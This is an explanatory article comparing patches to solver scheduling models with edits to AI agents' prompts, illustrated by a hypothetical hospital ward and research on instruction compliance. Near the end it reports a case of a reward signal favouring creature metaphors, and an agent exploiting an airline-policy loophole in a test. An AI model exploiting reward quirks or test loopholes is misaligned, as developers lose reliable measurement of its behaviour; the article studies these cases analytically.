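# Fixing discovered failures: adding constraints to solver models and editing the prompts of AI agents

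## Two systems, two ways of fixing a failure

Organisations that allocate people, vehicles or money under rules can automate the work in two ways. An analyst can write the rules as equations and inequalities, and a program called a solver then searches for an arrangement that satisfies all of them. Or a manager can write the rules in ordinary sentences and give them to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which handles requests one at a time. Researchers have worked on computer-made staff schedules since the 1950s. Language models that act under written instructions became practical only in the 2020s, so the record of maintaining them is much shorter.

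Solver models and AI agents both fail in use, and the people responsible for them tend to respond by adding a rule. A change made in response to an observed failure is a patch, whether it is an inequality added to a solver model or a sentence added to an agent's prompt. The two kinds of patch look similar, but they may behave differently after ten or a hundred have been added.

A hypothetical hospital ward uses both systems. It has 20 nurses and three shifts: early (07:00 to 15:00), late (15:00 to 23:00) and night (23:00 to 07:00). A solver builds each month's roster. Once the roster is out, nurses who want to trade shifts write to an agent, a language model that can look up the roster and change it. In March the solver gave one nurse, Amal, a Monday night shift followed by a Tuesday early shift, so she started the second at 07:00, just as the first ended. In April the agent approved a swap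 that gave her colleague Ben a night shift followed immediately by an early shift.

### The solver model

A solver model is a mathematical description of a decision problem. *Declarative Modeling with CP-SAT* (Krupke, 2026), a draft textbook on a free solver from Google, splits such a model into five parts: the entities involved, the parameters (data known in advance), the variables (what the solver may choose), the constraints and the objective. On the ward, the entities are nurses, days and shifts. The parameters include n[t,s], the number of nurses that shift s needs on day t, and a[i,t,s], which is 1 if nurse i is available for that shift and 0 if not. The variable x[i,t,s] is 1 if nurse i works shift s on day t and 0 if not. With 20 nurses and three shifts a day, a 30-day month has 20 × 30 × 3 = 1,800 variables. A plan, here a finished roster, is one complete set of values for these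 variables.

In March the ward's model had three families of constraints:

- Staffing: the sum of x[i,t,s] over all nurses equals n[t,s], for every day and shift.
- One shift a day: the sum of x[i,t,s] over the three shifts is at most 1, for every nurse and day.
- Availability: x[i,t,s] ≤ a[i,t,s], for every nurse, day and shift.

These are hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy. A plan that satisfies all of them is called feasible. The objective ranks the feasible plans, and here the solver minimises total wage cost. A model can also contain soft constraints, which a plan may break, but doing so adds a penalty to the objective.

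The solver made no mistake in March. Amal's night shift was dated Monday and her early shift Tuesday, so they didn't break the limit of one shift a day, and no other rule concerned rest. A rule about rest between days is easy to leave out. Krupke's main example, a hospital ward, has rules for staffing, availability, skills and double-booking, but not for rest between one day and the next. Google's *Employee Scheduling*, a tutorial for the same solver, mentions a ban on two shifts in a row as a typical constraint but omits it from the code. In all five rosters that the tutorial prints, Nurse 3 works the last shift of the first day and the first shift of the second (assuming that the shift numbers follow the clock). Both examples are deliberately simplified for teaching, so they show only how easily a model can look complete without the rule.

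The tutorial's problem is small enough to count by hand. Four nurses cover three shifts on each of three days, and Google gives 5,184 feasible rosters. A different nurse is off each day, which can happen in 24 ways, and each of those leaves 216 ways to assign the shifts. In 132 of the 216, no nurse works the last shift one day and the first shift the next. So 3,168 rosters would satisfy a rest rule and 2,016 would break it. The five printed examples are therefore less of a coincidence than they look.

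### The agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names three components of an agent: a language model, tools (functions through which the model can fetch information or take action) and instructions. The software runs the model in a loop, passing it the result of each tool call, until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches another stopping condition. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which are set before any user writes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also counts the tools, outside data and the message history as part of what the model receives at each step.

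The ward's system prompt required the agent to approve a swap if both nurses agreed, both had the skills for their new shifts, and neither ended up with two shifts on the same date. Ben had a Monday night shift and a Wednesday early shift. He asked to trade the Wednesday shift for Carla's Tuesday early shift. The agent called a tool to fetch both nurses' weeks, found that all three conditions held, and called a second tool to change the roster, which left Ben with an early shift on Tuesday straight after his Monday night shift.

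So the same rule was missing from both systems. The solver had no other information about nurses' need for sleep, but the language model's training text presumably contains a good deal about tired nurses, so on another run it might well have flagged the problem without being instructed to.

Each approach is recommended as easier to maintain, but in comparison with a different alternative. OpenAI suggests agents over conventional rule-based automation where rulesets have become so large that updates are costly or error-prone. Krupke argues that a new requirement can be added to a solver model as one extra line, while a hand-written algorithm might need a redesign. Neither compares agents with solver models, so the ward can't tell from these recommendations which of its two systems will be easier to keep repairing.

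### The two patches

| | Monthly roster | Shift swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Solver assigned an early shift straight after a night shift | Agent approved a swap with the same result |
| Patch | x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] ≤ 1 for every nurse i and day t | "Never approve a swap that puts an early shift directly after a night shift." |
| Location | The solver model | The system prompt |

The left side of the inequality is 1 if a nurse works the night on day t but not the early on day t+1, which is allowed, and 2 if she works both, which makes the plan infeasible. This one line covers all 29 pairs of neighbouring days in a 30-day month, so 20 nurses give 580 inequalities. Apart from small numerical tolerances, the solver cannot return a plan that breaks any of them. By contrast, the sentence in the prompt is one more piece of text that influences the language model's output. It makes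 bad approvals rarer, but only testing can show by how much.

The ward could have used a softer rule. *A Flexible Mixed Integer Programming framework for Nurse Scheduling* (2012) treats a similar rule, no morning shift after an afternoon shift, as a preference that can be modeled as either a hard constraint or a penalty in the objective. The ward's soft version would be x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] ≤ 1 + v[i,t], where v[i,t] is 0 or 1 and each v[i,t] equal to 1 adds a fixed penalty to the minimized objective. The solver would then assign the bad pair only when avoiding it would increase the rest of the objective by more than the penalty. In English, the corresponding change is to replace "never" with "avoid", which doesn't specify how large the penalty for an exception is.

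### The repair loop

Each patch is one turn of a loop with six steps: notice, diagnose, edit, test, release, maintain.

Somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can fix it. This is easier with a roster, because the whole ward looks at the same document. *Test-Driven Development with CP-SAT*, a draft chapter that builds a nurse-rostering model step by step, makes this point about its own example, which enforces rest periods but doesn't limit nurses to one shift a day (the reverse of the ward's problem). It says that people who know the work would probably spot the omission as soon as they saw a realistic roster. The agent's failures are harder to notice because its decisions are spread across hundreds of short conversations, and the ward heard about Ben's swap only because Ben complained.

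The next step is to diagnose the failure, and the obvious explanation may be wrong. Krupke warns that a surprising share of apparent model errors are actually errors in the data. For example, someone might have entered Amal's night shift as a late one. The agent's failure has more possible causes. The prompt may lack the rule or state it in a way that the language model failed to follow, or the lookup tool may have returned last week's roster.

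The edit takes minutes in both systems, and the ward then tests it. To test the solver model, the ward can rebuild the March roster and check it for a night shift followed by an early shift. To test the agent, the ward can resubmit Ben's request, preferably several times, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Anthropic describes teams without stored tests as waiting for complaints, reproducing the problem by hand, fixing it and hoping that nothing else broke.

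A more careful team keeps a regression suite, a stored set of cases that it reruns after every change. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* does this for coding agents, which write and edit software under standing instructions in a context file such as CLAUDE.md. Every production incident becomes a permanent test, the suite runs whenever someone changes the instructions, and the team reviews any change that lowers the pass rate before releasing it. The ward could do the same with its prompt. After release, the inequality takes effect in the next roster and the sentence in the next conversation.

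Maintenance continues indefinitely. Somebody must keep the patch, its test and the reason for it, and review all three whenever the shift times change or the supplier updates the agent's language model.

A released patch has a side effect when it changes behaviour it was not meant to change. For example, after the edit, the agent might start asking nurses for a reason whenever a swap involves a night shift, even if the swap leaves everyone well rested. Such a change may be harmless.

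A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. In August, with six nurses on leave, the old solver model could still produce a roster. The patched model might have no feasible roster, even though it applies the ward's rule exactly as written, because the only way to staff one Tuesday was to call in somebody who had worked Monday night, which the patch forbids.

The repair loop has converged when failures of the covered kinds no longer occur, or occur below a stated rate. The ward might set that rate at one night-then-early pair per thousand approved swaps. It is hard to check whether a problem has been fixed without a stated kind of failure and a stated rate.

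Hidden debt is a future problem that past patches have created and current tests do not reveal. Suppose the ward later turns some night shifts into on-call duty from home but still records them as "night". A nurse who slept undisturbed could safely work the next early shift, but the inequality still rules it out. Every test passes, yet each month the ward pays for an agency nurse it does not need. *Test-Driven Development with CP-SAT* warns of a similar danger in growing models, a subtle bug that excludes good solutions without any error message.

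### The written rules and what the hospital wanted

The hospital presumably wanted rested nurses, not just a ban on one particular pair of shifts. Occupational-health researchers call a gap of less than 11 hours between two shifts a quick return. *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*, a plan for a review of the evidence, links quick returns to short sleep, insufficient recovery and a higher risk of injury. It also cites the European Union's working time directive, which calls for at least 11 hours of rest in every 24.

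Under the ward's shift times, a night followed by an early leaves no rest. A late followed by an early leaves eight hours (23:00 to 07:00), as does a night followed by a late (07:00 to 15:00). Of the nine possible pairs of shifts on neighbouring days, only these three leave less than 11 hours. *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (2023) forbids the same three in its test problems. Both of the ward's patches cover only one pair, because only that pair had caused a failure.

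Even for that pair, both patches miss some cases. The April model contains no variable for 1 May, so unless somebody carries the data over, a nurse can work the night of 30 April and the early shift the next morning. The rules of a research contest, *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015), close this gap by checking a nurse's first day against the last shift of the previous period. The agent's sentence is ambiguous about some swaps. If a nurse who already has a Tuesday early shift takes over a colleague's Monday night, she ends up with a night before an early. A sensible reader would refuse the swap, but a literal reader could argue that the sentence doesn't apply because the swap didn't put an early shift anywhere.

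Rules can also be stricter than intended. *Protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* acknowledges that quick returns let people compress their working week and earn longer stretches of days off. Some nurses will therefore ask for them. An agent that departs from the expected answer may also occasionally serve people better. Anthropic reports that in a test about booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and "failed" the test as written, while giving the user a better solution. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the standard, since the customer would be pleased but an airline that had meant to close the loophole might not be.

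Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have names for the two standards. According to Analytics India Magazine, the ideal specification is what the designers want, and the design specification is the version they put into the system. For the ward, let F be the set of rosters and swaps that the written rules allow, and W the set that the hospital would accept if asked. The system converges to the written rules if its results fall in F, always or at a stated rate, and to what the hospital wanted if they fall in W. A patched roster can be in F but outside W, for example if it still gives Amal eight hours between a night shift and a late shift.

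Two questions remain about each repair loop. The first is whether the share of results outside F drops to zero, or at least below a rate the ward has set, as patches accumulate. The second is whether the share outside W drops with it, once the ward also counts the harmless rosters and swaps that its patches now rule out.

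## What a new constraint changes in a solver model

The ward's rest rule forbids an early shift straight after a night shift. Adding it to the model restricts which rosters the solver may return but doesn't change any roster's objective value. Every guarantee about a new hard constraint follows from these two facts.

Let F be the set of rosters that the written rules allow before the change, and R the set of all rosters that satisfy the new rule. After the change, the solver chooses from F ∩ R, the rosters that belong to both sets. Every roster in F ∩ R was already in F, so:

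- A roster that the new rule excludes stays out. Later rules can only remove more rosters, so none of them can bring it back.
- The lowest cost stays the same or rises. The cheapest roster in F ∩ R was available before the change, so the old optimum cannot have cost more.
- The order of additions makes no difference, because (F ∩ R₁) ∩ R₂ and (F ∩ R₂) ∩ R₁ are the same set.
- If the current best roster satisfies the new rule, it remains optimal. Nothing in F was cheaper, and F ∩ R contains nothing new. (If several rosters tie for the lowest cost, the solver may still return a different one.)

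These guarantees apply to two versions of a model with the same data and the same objective. The May roster may well cost less than the April roster despite an extra rule if, for example, fewer nurses are on leave. If somebody deletes the rule, the rosters it excluded are allowed again. If F ∩ R is empty, there is no best roster.

The two guarantees about cost also assume that the solver finds the true optimum, which it often can't do in a large model. When it doesn't, an extra constraint can improve the plan that people receive, even though it can never lower the true minimum. Chaplin, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Final Exam Scheduling at Bucknell University*, built a timetabling model with 300,000 to 400,000 yes-or-no variables. The solver generally could not finish, and some of its timetables were no better than those staff had made by hand. The researchers then scheduled the largest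 courses first, added constraints that held those exams in place, and solved for the rest. With 20 groups of courses fixed, the solver's preprocessing cut the model from 352,056 variables to 76,722, and the solver could usually find the best timetable for what remained. In one semester's trials, a run that fixed only 10 groups gave a result more than three times as bad as any other run. The unrestricted model must contain a timetable at least as good as any from these runs, but the solver hadn't found it.

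### Five rosters

Suppose that the ward's model allows only five rosters.

| Roster | Cost | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | An early shift straight after a night shift |
| B | 102 | One nurse works every weekend |
| C | 103 | An early shift straight after a night shift |
| D | 106 | None |
| E | 110 | None |

The solver returns A. The ward adds the rest rule (Rule 1), which removes A and C, and the solver returns B. Nobody had asked for a limit on weekends, because B is the first roster anyone has seen that needs one. The ward now adds Rule 2, that no nurse may work every weekend. In a month with four weekends, let w[i,k] be 1 if nurse i works on weekend k. Rule 2 is then w[i,1] + w[i,2] + w[i,3] + w[i,4] ≤ 3 for every nurse, together with constraints x[i,t,s] ≤ w[i,k] that set w[i,k] to 1 whenever the nurse has a shift on that weekend. Rule 2 removes B, and the solver returns D.

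Dropping Rule 1 would now save 6, although the cost rose by only 2, from 100 to 102, when the ward added it. Roster A satisfies Rule 2, so without Rule 1 the solver would choose that roster again, at a cost of 100.

| Rules in force | Best roster | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A | 100 |
| Rule 1 only | B | 102 |
| Rule 2 only | A | 100 |
| Both | D | 106 |

Dropping Rule 2 instead would save 4. The two savings add up to 10, although the rules together cost only 6, because dropping either rule makes A or B available again, and dropping the other then saves less. If the ward had added the rules in the opposite order, the final roster would still be D, but Rule 2 would have seemed free and Rule 1 would have seemed to cost 6. So if the ward records each rule's cost on the day it adds the rule, the recorded costs will depend on the order and will go out of date as it adds or drops other rules.

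### How far the best plan can move

Roster B might differ from roster A by two shifts or two hundred. The solver compares total costs and doesn't account for how far a new roster departs from one people have already seen, unless the model penalizes or limits changes.

*Optimization and Persistence* (Brown, Dell and Wood, 1997) describes how disruptive this can be. A United States Coast Guard district used an optimisation model to schedule 16 cutters (patrol ships) over 13 weeks. After the district published its summer 1994 schedule, a three-week absence of one cutter, the *Sanibel*, was postponed by three weeks. The model's new optimal schedule contained 52 major changes, each adding or removing a week of patrol for one cutter, and these affected 11 of the 16 cutters and 12 of the 13 weeks. Here the data changed, but a new constraint can have the same effect because it also changes which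 plans are feasible.

The researchers then turned the original objective, time in transit, into a constraint with a limit of 570 hours, the time the published schedule had needed. The new objective was to change that schedule as little as possible. The revised schedule had 11 major changes, five of them for the *Sanibel* itself, so most of the earlier 52 had been avoidable.

After adding Rule 1, the ward could do the same by requiring the cost to be at most 102 and minimising the number of variables that differ from roster A. That number is the sum of x over all variables that were 0 in A, plus the sum of (1 − x) over all variables that were 1. Brown and colleagues report that large, unnecessary revisions are among the most common causes of complaints about optimisation, so the extra solve is probably worthwhile.

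It wouldn't have prevented roster B, though, because B is the only one of the five rosters that satisfies Rule 1 and costs at most 102. More generally, a roster can be very close to the old one and still make one person work every weekend. The old roster shared out the weekends tolerably by coincidence, and once the cheapest roster became infeasible, nothing in the model required its replacement to do the same.

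### What a rule costs

In a linear program, the objective and constraints are linear and the variables can take fractional values. The solver for such a model reports a shadow price for each constraint along with the solution. The shadow price is the change in the optimal objective value per unit change in the constraint's limit.

For example, suppose the ward must cover 300 hours of absence next month. It can pay its own nurses €30 an hour for overtime, up to 200 hours in total, and agency nurses €50 an hour without limit. The cheapest mix is 200 hours of overtime and 100 agency hours, which costs €11,000. If the ward allowed one more hour of overtime, that hour would replace an agency hour and save €20. So the shadow price of the overtime limit is €20 an hour.

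That price holds only until the limit reaches 300 hours. Beyond that, there are no agency hours left to replace, so raising the limit further saves nothing. Raising the limit by 200 hours, or abolishing it, would therefore save 100 × €20 = €2,000, not the 200 × €20 = €4,000 that the shadow price suggests. In a linear program that minimises cost, a shadow price can overstate the saving from loosening a limit but can't understate it.

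A roster model is an integer program, because a nurse either works a shift or doesn't, and its lowest cost moves in jumps as a constraint's limit changes. The rest rule, x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] ≤ 1, has a limit of 1. Raising the limit to 1.5 changes nothing, since the left side is always 0, 1 or 2. Raising it to 2 removes the rule and saves 6 in the five-roster example, so no price per unit describes the effect. A solver can calculate shadow prices for a relaxed version of the model in which nurses may work half a shift, but those prices apply to a different, easier problem.

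The ward also can't tell from the current roster how much a rule raises the lowest cost. In a linear program, a constraint with room to spare at the optimum has a shadow price of zero, and dropping it leaves the lowest cost unchanged. This isn't true of integer programs. In roster D, every nurse might have a day off after each night shift, so the left side of the rest rule never reaches 2 and often stays at 0. The rule would look irrelevant, but dropping it would bring back roster A.

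The reliable way to measure a rule's effect on cost is to solve the model again without the rule and compare the two costs. With ten rules, this takes ten extra solves. The savings from removing rules one at a time don't sum to the savings from removing them together, so a complete answer would require a solve for every combination of rules, and ten rules have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Ye, Jovine and colleagues (2024), in *Cornell University Uses Integer Programming to Optimize Final Exam Scheduling*, measured how much a rule worsened the exam schedule. Cornell's registrar often asked them to keep certain evenings and a Sunday morning free of exams. They reran part of their scheduling procedure on the spring 2024 data with up to four of these slots excluded, and counted how many times students had badly spaced exams.

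| Slots excluded | Three exams in a row | Two exams back to back | Two exams within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,011 | 2,397 |
| 1 | 25 | 2,101 | 2,297 |
| 2 | 30 | 1,881 | 2,573 |
| 3 | 33 | 1,868 | 2,474 |
| 4 | 41 | 1,993 | 2,772 |

The number of students with three exams in a row rose with every exclusion, but the number with two exams back to back was slightly lower with four slots excluded than with none. That number could fall because the guarantee about cost applies only to the weighted total that the solver minimises, not to each part of it. The procedure also works in stages, so its timetables may not be optimal. As a result of these measurements, the team worked with the registrar to open more slots from spring 2024.

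Chaplin and colleagues estimated the value of loosening a constraint at Bucknell, the six-day limit on its exam period. They counted students with at least one serious inconvenience, such as back-to-back exams or three exams within 24 hours. The count was 603 with the current six days, 932 with five and 306 with seven. A university can weigh figures like these against the cost of keeping its buildings open for another day.

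### Banning one plan or a class of plans

Rule 1 removed roster C as well as A, although nobody had seen C. A ward in a hurry might have banned only A. If the ward needs 12 nurses a day, a 30-day roster has 360 variables equal to 1, and the ward can ban that roster by requiring those variables to sum to at most 359. The solver must then change at least one of those assignments, but every other roster, including C, remains available.

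In the five-roster example, banning A leads to B, and banning B leads to C. After two patches the ward again has an early shift straight after a night shift, and reaching D takes a third patch. A real model contains far more near-copies. If two other nurses trade shifts on another day, the new roster has the same fault and may well have the same cost. In Google's small scheduling tutorial, banning each roster that breaks a rest rule individually would take 2,016 constraints. A rule covering the whole class takes eight, one for each of the four nurses on each of the two pairs of consecutive days.

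A ban on one plan also stops having any effect once the data changes, while the rest rule applies every month. March's roster is built around March's dates and holidays, so it wouldn't be a candidate for April even without the ban.

Banning a single plan is appealing because nobody has to work out what was wrong with it. To write a class rule, somebody must decide which feature of roster A caused the trouble, and may make the rule too narrow or too broad. If the rule mentions only Amal, the solver can give the same pair of shifts to Ben. If it forbids any nurse to work a night and an early shift in the same week, it also rules out rosters with three days of rest between the two shifts.

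Single-plan bans are useful for listing alternatives. In *Scheduling a Major College Basketball Conference*, Nemhauser and Trick used them to schedule the 1997–98 season of the Atlantic Coast Conference, a league of nine American universities. One step was to choose nine patterns of home games, away games and free dates, one for each team. After each solve, they added a constraint that at most eight of the nine patterns just chosen could appear together again, then re-solved. They stopped when no acceptable set remained, which gave them a complete list of 17 sets. For faults they already knew about, they used class rules, such as a ban on more than two away games in a row.

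### Rules that came from rejected plans

The basketball schedule also shows people discovering their own requirements. In a simplified account, the 17 sets of patterns led to 826 timetables, each with 362,880 ways to assign the teams. A computer checked all 300 million combinations in about 24 hours and found 17 schedules that satisfied every rule. The researchers narrowed these to three, and the conference chose one after consulting its television partners.

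Nemhauser and Trick admit that the real process was much messier. They conservatively estimate that they generated 10 billion candidates, and they went back and forth with the conference many times. Many of the rules arose late, as the conference and the television networks clarified or changed their requests. Nemhauser and Trick thank a conference official for pointing out flaws in early schedules, but they don't report how many schedules the conference rejected, so the paper can't show how quickly the objections stopped. They explain that the conference found it difficult to say what it required until it had sample schedules to react to. They could produce a new schedule within a day, and they thought this speed was essential. Another researcher later solved the problem in under a minute, according to Walsh's *prob011*, an entry in a collection of test problems.

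Even with faster solvers, people still need to look at the results. *Albert Breer Details How the NFL Built the 2026 Schedule* (Breer, 2026) reports that the American football league's planners cut hundreds of thousands of possibilities down to 6,000 "playable" schedules. They then picked a leading candidate and compared others with it game by game. In those comparisons, they presumably look for some things that have never been made into constraints.

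In 2001 Netherlands Railways planned to keep drivers and conductors on fewer routes and to let them change trains, in principle, only at their meal break, so that one late train would delay fewer others. Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues report in *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (2004) that an optimisation program generated duties under these rules, which became known as "Church Circles". When the staff learned the details, they went on strike for several days, complaining mainly of monotony.

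Under the agreement that followed, the company's works council could develop an alternative. Its consultants talked to 700 employees and invited 300, selected at random, to a series of conferences. Analysts translated the employees' preferences into settings for the model, ran it, and took the results back to the conferences. This took hundreds of runs. One of the resulting rules defined the repetition in a duty as the number of routes it contains divided by the number of different routes. A duty with 12 routes, only four of them different, has a repetition of 3. The average had to be below 2.7 over all duties and below 3.0 at each of the 29 depots. This turned "more variety" into a limit that a solver could enforce and that covered every future duty, not just the ones that had caused the strikes.

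Abbink and colleagues also report that the schedules produced under the new rules cut personnel costs by 1.2%, or about $4.8 million a year. This doesn't show that the variety rules saved money. The railway had replaced its old rules, not just added to them, so the guarantee that cost can only stay the same or rise doesn't apply. The saving also comes from comparing the duties for the 2004 timetable with those for 2003, and the new rules had already taken effect in December 2002. To measure the cost of variety, the analysts would have had to solve the same timetable with and without the variety rules. The company expected that loosening some constraints would reduce costs by a further 2.5% in 2005. One proposal was to cut the minimum time for changing trains from 25 minutes to 20.

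*An ALNS Heuristic for the Dynamic Railway Crew Planning Problem* (Koot, 2023) describes the rules as still in use, but they did not settle the argument about monotony. Shortly before the 2017 timetable began, drivers and conductors stopped work at Amsterdam's main station because they feared that fixed routes were coming back. NL Times reported that the company denied this but conceded that the schedule had too little variety and promised to adjust it. If that schedule met the written limits, as it presumably did, the limits still allowed duties that the staff found too repetitive.

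## What a new instruction changes in an agent

The ward's other patch was a sentence in the agent's system prompt: "Never approve a swap that puts an early shift directly after a night shift." This edit changes only the text from which the language model generates its output, so the agent can still write any reply and make any tool call that it could before.

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Let s be the system prompt, x everything else the model has received (the nurse's message, the results of tool calls) and y a complete reply. The probability that the agent replies y is P(y | s, x), the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each calculated from s, x and the tokens already written. The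 patch replaces s with a longer prompt s′, so the probability of y becomes P(y | s′, x).

The prompt enters every one of these calculations. A patch can therefore change the probability of any reply to any request, including requests that have nothing to do with night shifts, although many of the changes will be too small to matter. The standard formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities also never produces exactly zero, so the bad approval remains possible in principle. (Some software drops the least likely tokens before picking, but the cut-off depends on the probabilities, and the ward's rule plays no part in it.)

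Developers train language models to follow instructions, so "never approve" will usually make approval less likely in the cases it describes.

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 swap requests a year, and 10 of them would put an early shift straight after a night shift. With invented figures, the patch might have these effects:

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent approves a bad swap | 70% | 2% |
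| Chance that it refuses or queries a harmless swap | 3% | 5% |

Bad approvals fall from seven a year to one every five years. The number of harmless swaps that the agent refuses or queries rises from about 30 a year to about 50. The ward might happily accept that, but it won't find out if it tests the patch only by resubmitting Ben's request. (The next section covers measured side effects.)

The guarantees that hold for a solver model don't carry over:

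| | New hard constraint | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A result that an earlier rule excluded | Stays excluded | Can return after a later edit |
| A result that already satisfied the new rule | Stays optimal if it was optimal before | Can change |
| The order of the rules | Makes no difference to what is allowed | Can matter, because a different order is a different text |

The same looseness can help the ward. The inequality covers only night-then-early pairs, but an agent with the new sentence in its prompt might also become more likely to question a swap that leaves a nurse only eight hours between a late shift and an early one. The hospital would want the agent to question such swaps, even though the written rule doesn't mention them.

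### Naming what the rule forbids

A prohibition usually has to name what it forbids, which puts the unwanted word into the model's context. Psychologists have found that people told not to think of something tend to think of it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found a similar rebound in language models right after an instruction of the form "do not mention X". The rebound grew when longer or related text followed the instruction.

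*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) classifies cases in which a model said a word it had been told not to say. In 39.9% of these failures, the instruction had lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to prevent the failure. In 32.9%, the instruction had made little difference. In the remaining 27% or so, naming the word had raised its probability. These percentages cover only failures, so they don't measure how often prohibitions fail. The paper suggests naming a category instead, such as "do not mention any cities" rather than "do not say Paris".

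Software can also block forbidden tokens while a model is writing. *Don't Say It!* (2026), which has language models play the party game Taboo, compares this method with a request in the prompt. Blocking is close to a hard constraint, but it wouldn't help the ward. The tool calls that approve good and bad swaps differ only in the names and dates, so there is no word to block.

### What happened when maintainers added rules

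Added instructions often have the intended effect. The largest body of evidence comes from coding agents. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Agent Skills, folders of instructions whose main file, SKILL.md, tells a coding agent how a project works. The study reconstructed the histories of 3,159 Skills from 856 public repositories. The first and last versions differed in 2,608 of them, and 55% of these revisions added or deleted a rule or a step in a procedure.

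The researchers built 396 probes from lines that maintainers had added. Each probe is a realistic request that calls for the new rule without mentioning it. For example, a Skill for organising notes had gained an instruction to read the file `knowledge/projects/_index.md`. The probe asked for help filing a note about a marketing strategy in the right project folder, and an answer passed if it contained that path. Sixteen models each answered five times with the old version of the Skill and five times with the new one. None of the 80 answers given with the old version passed, but 43 of the 80 given with the new one did.

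Compliance, the share of answers that passed the check, rose for all 21 models in the study. For the 16 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), average compliance on a common set of 300 probes rose from about 25% to about 66%, a gain of 41 percentage points. Individual gains ranged from 34 to 45 points. Five closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained 42 to 45 points on a smaller set. About a third of the open-weight models' answers still failed with the rule in the prompt, whereas a hard constraint would have prevented all of these failures.

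Most of the gain came from rules that added information missing from the old Skill. When the old Skill didn't mention the relevant command or path, compliance started at 5% and rose by 51 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the old Skill already included it, compliance started at 61% and rose by only 8 points, partly because there was less room to improve. In control tests on four models, adding just the new rule's line to the old Skill produced about two thirds of the full effect, while adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect.

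The check only searches for a string of characters, so it can pass an answer that mentions the right path but misuses it, or fail one that follows the rule but words it differently. Two people judged 240 of the answers without knowing which version the model had read. Nearly all the answers that passed the check did follow the rule, but it failed 18% of the answers that one judge considered compliant and 27% of those that the other did. By the judges' labels, the gain was about 52 points, so the check probably understates it.

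The selection of rules is a bigger problem for the ward. The check has to find a distinctive string, and only 17% of the candidate rules survived the filter. Prohibitions made up 22% of the rules the researchers kept and 32% of those they rejected. The ward's sentence wouldn't have qualified, because it contains no command, path or identifier. To follow it, the agent has to compare the shifts on neighbouring days, which is harder than repeating a file name. The models also answered without extended reasoning, which many current agents use and which might have helped with such rules.

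### Whether new text weakens old rules

A new line could make a model less likely to follow the lines around it. To test this, Wang and colleagues built another 1,349 probes, which they call dilution probes. Each tests a rule whose line is identical in the old and new versions, so any change in compliance must come from the rest of the revision or from chance.

In the 154 of these probes whose revisions changed only prose or examples, four models followed the untouched rule slightly more often after the revision, by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.4). The researchers had decided before the run to treat differences within 8 points as negligible. They also report that lengthening the document around an unchanged line had no detectable effect, though the paper's main text gives no figure for this.

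This is decent evidence that not every added sentence weakens the older ones. It is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a rule, because the 154 revisions are the ones that didn't seem to change any rules.

Extreme length did reduce the gain from a new rule, which fell from 42 points to 27 when the Skill filled three quarters of the model's context window. Wang and colleagues also placed probes inside a long context like the one a coding agent accumulates, with tool descriptions and a record of earlier work. About three fifths of the gain remained at 15,000 tokens and about two fifths at 40,000.

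### Smaller gains in agents

Agents that carried out tasks gained less than models that answered a single question. Wang and colleagues gave four agents 80 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project where they could run commands. The researchers recorded whether each agent took the action the new rule required, such as running a particular command or reading a particular file.

In everyday use, an agent usually sees only a Skill's name and description at first, and opens the full text only if it decides the Skill is relevant. The last column gives the gain under this on-demand loading. The other columns apply when the full text is in the prompt from the start.

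| Agent's model | Required action, old Skill | Required action, new Skill | Gain (points) | Gain with on-demand loading (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% | 20 | 8 |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% | 19 | 19 |

The average gain was 23 points with the text preloaded and 12 points with it available on demand, so the agents kept about 51% of the preloaded gain, with a wide confidence interval of 28% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its whole gain, while the three open-weight models kept about 38% of theirs.

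Qwen 3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened the file in nearly nine out of ten attempts. But the sandbox displayed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a command's output, which hid the new rule in about 30% of readings. When the rule was displayed, Sonnet took the required action 88% of the time and Qwen 61%. So a released instruction can have no effect either because the agent never sees it or because the agent sees it and does something else.

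Taking the required action doesn't guarantee a correct result. Human judges, who didn't know which version an agent had used, rated the two Qwen models' final results correct 13 percentage points more often with the new Skill. For Sonnet the increase was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

All of these gains are for requests that need the rule. From a sample of later changes to the same projects, Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of requests need it. If the rule had no effect on the rest, the average gain per request in single answers would be about 0.25 × 41 ≈ 10 points. It did have a slight effect, as six models included the rule's command or path 2 to 6 points more often on 260 requests that didn't need it.

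### The goblins

Most of the gain in the Skill study came from rules that named a command or path the old Skill hadn't mentioned. Other patches work against a habit the model acquired in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one in detail.

OpenAI had trained its models for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. It used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality turned out to give higher scores to metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI later audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

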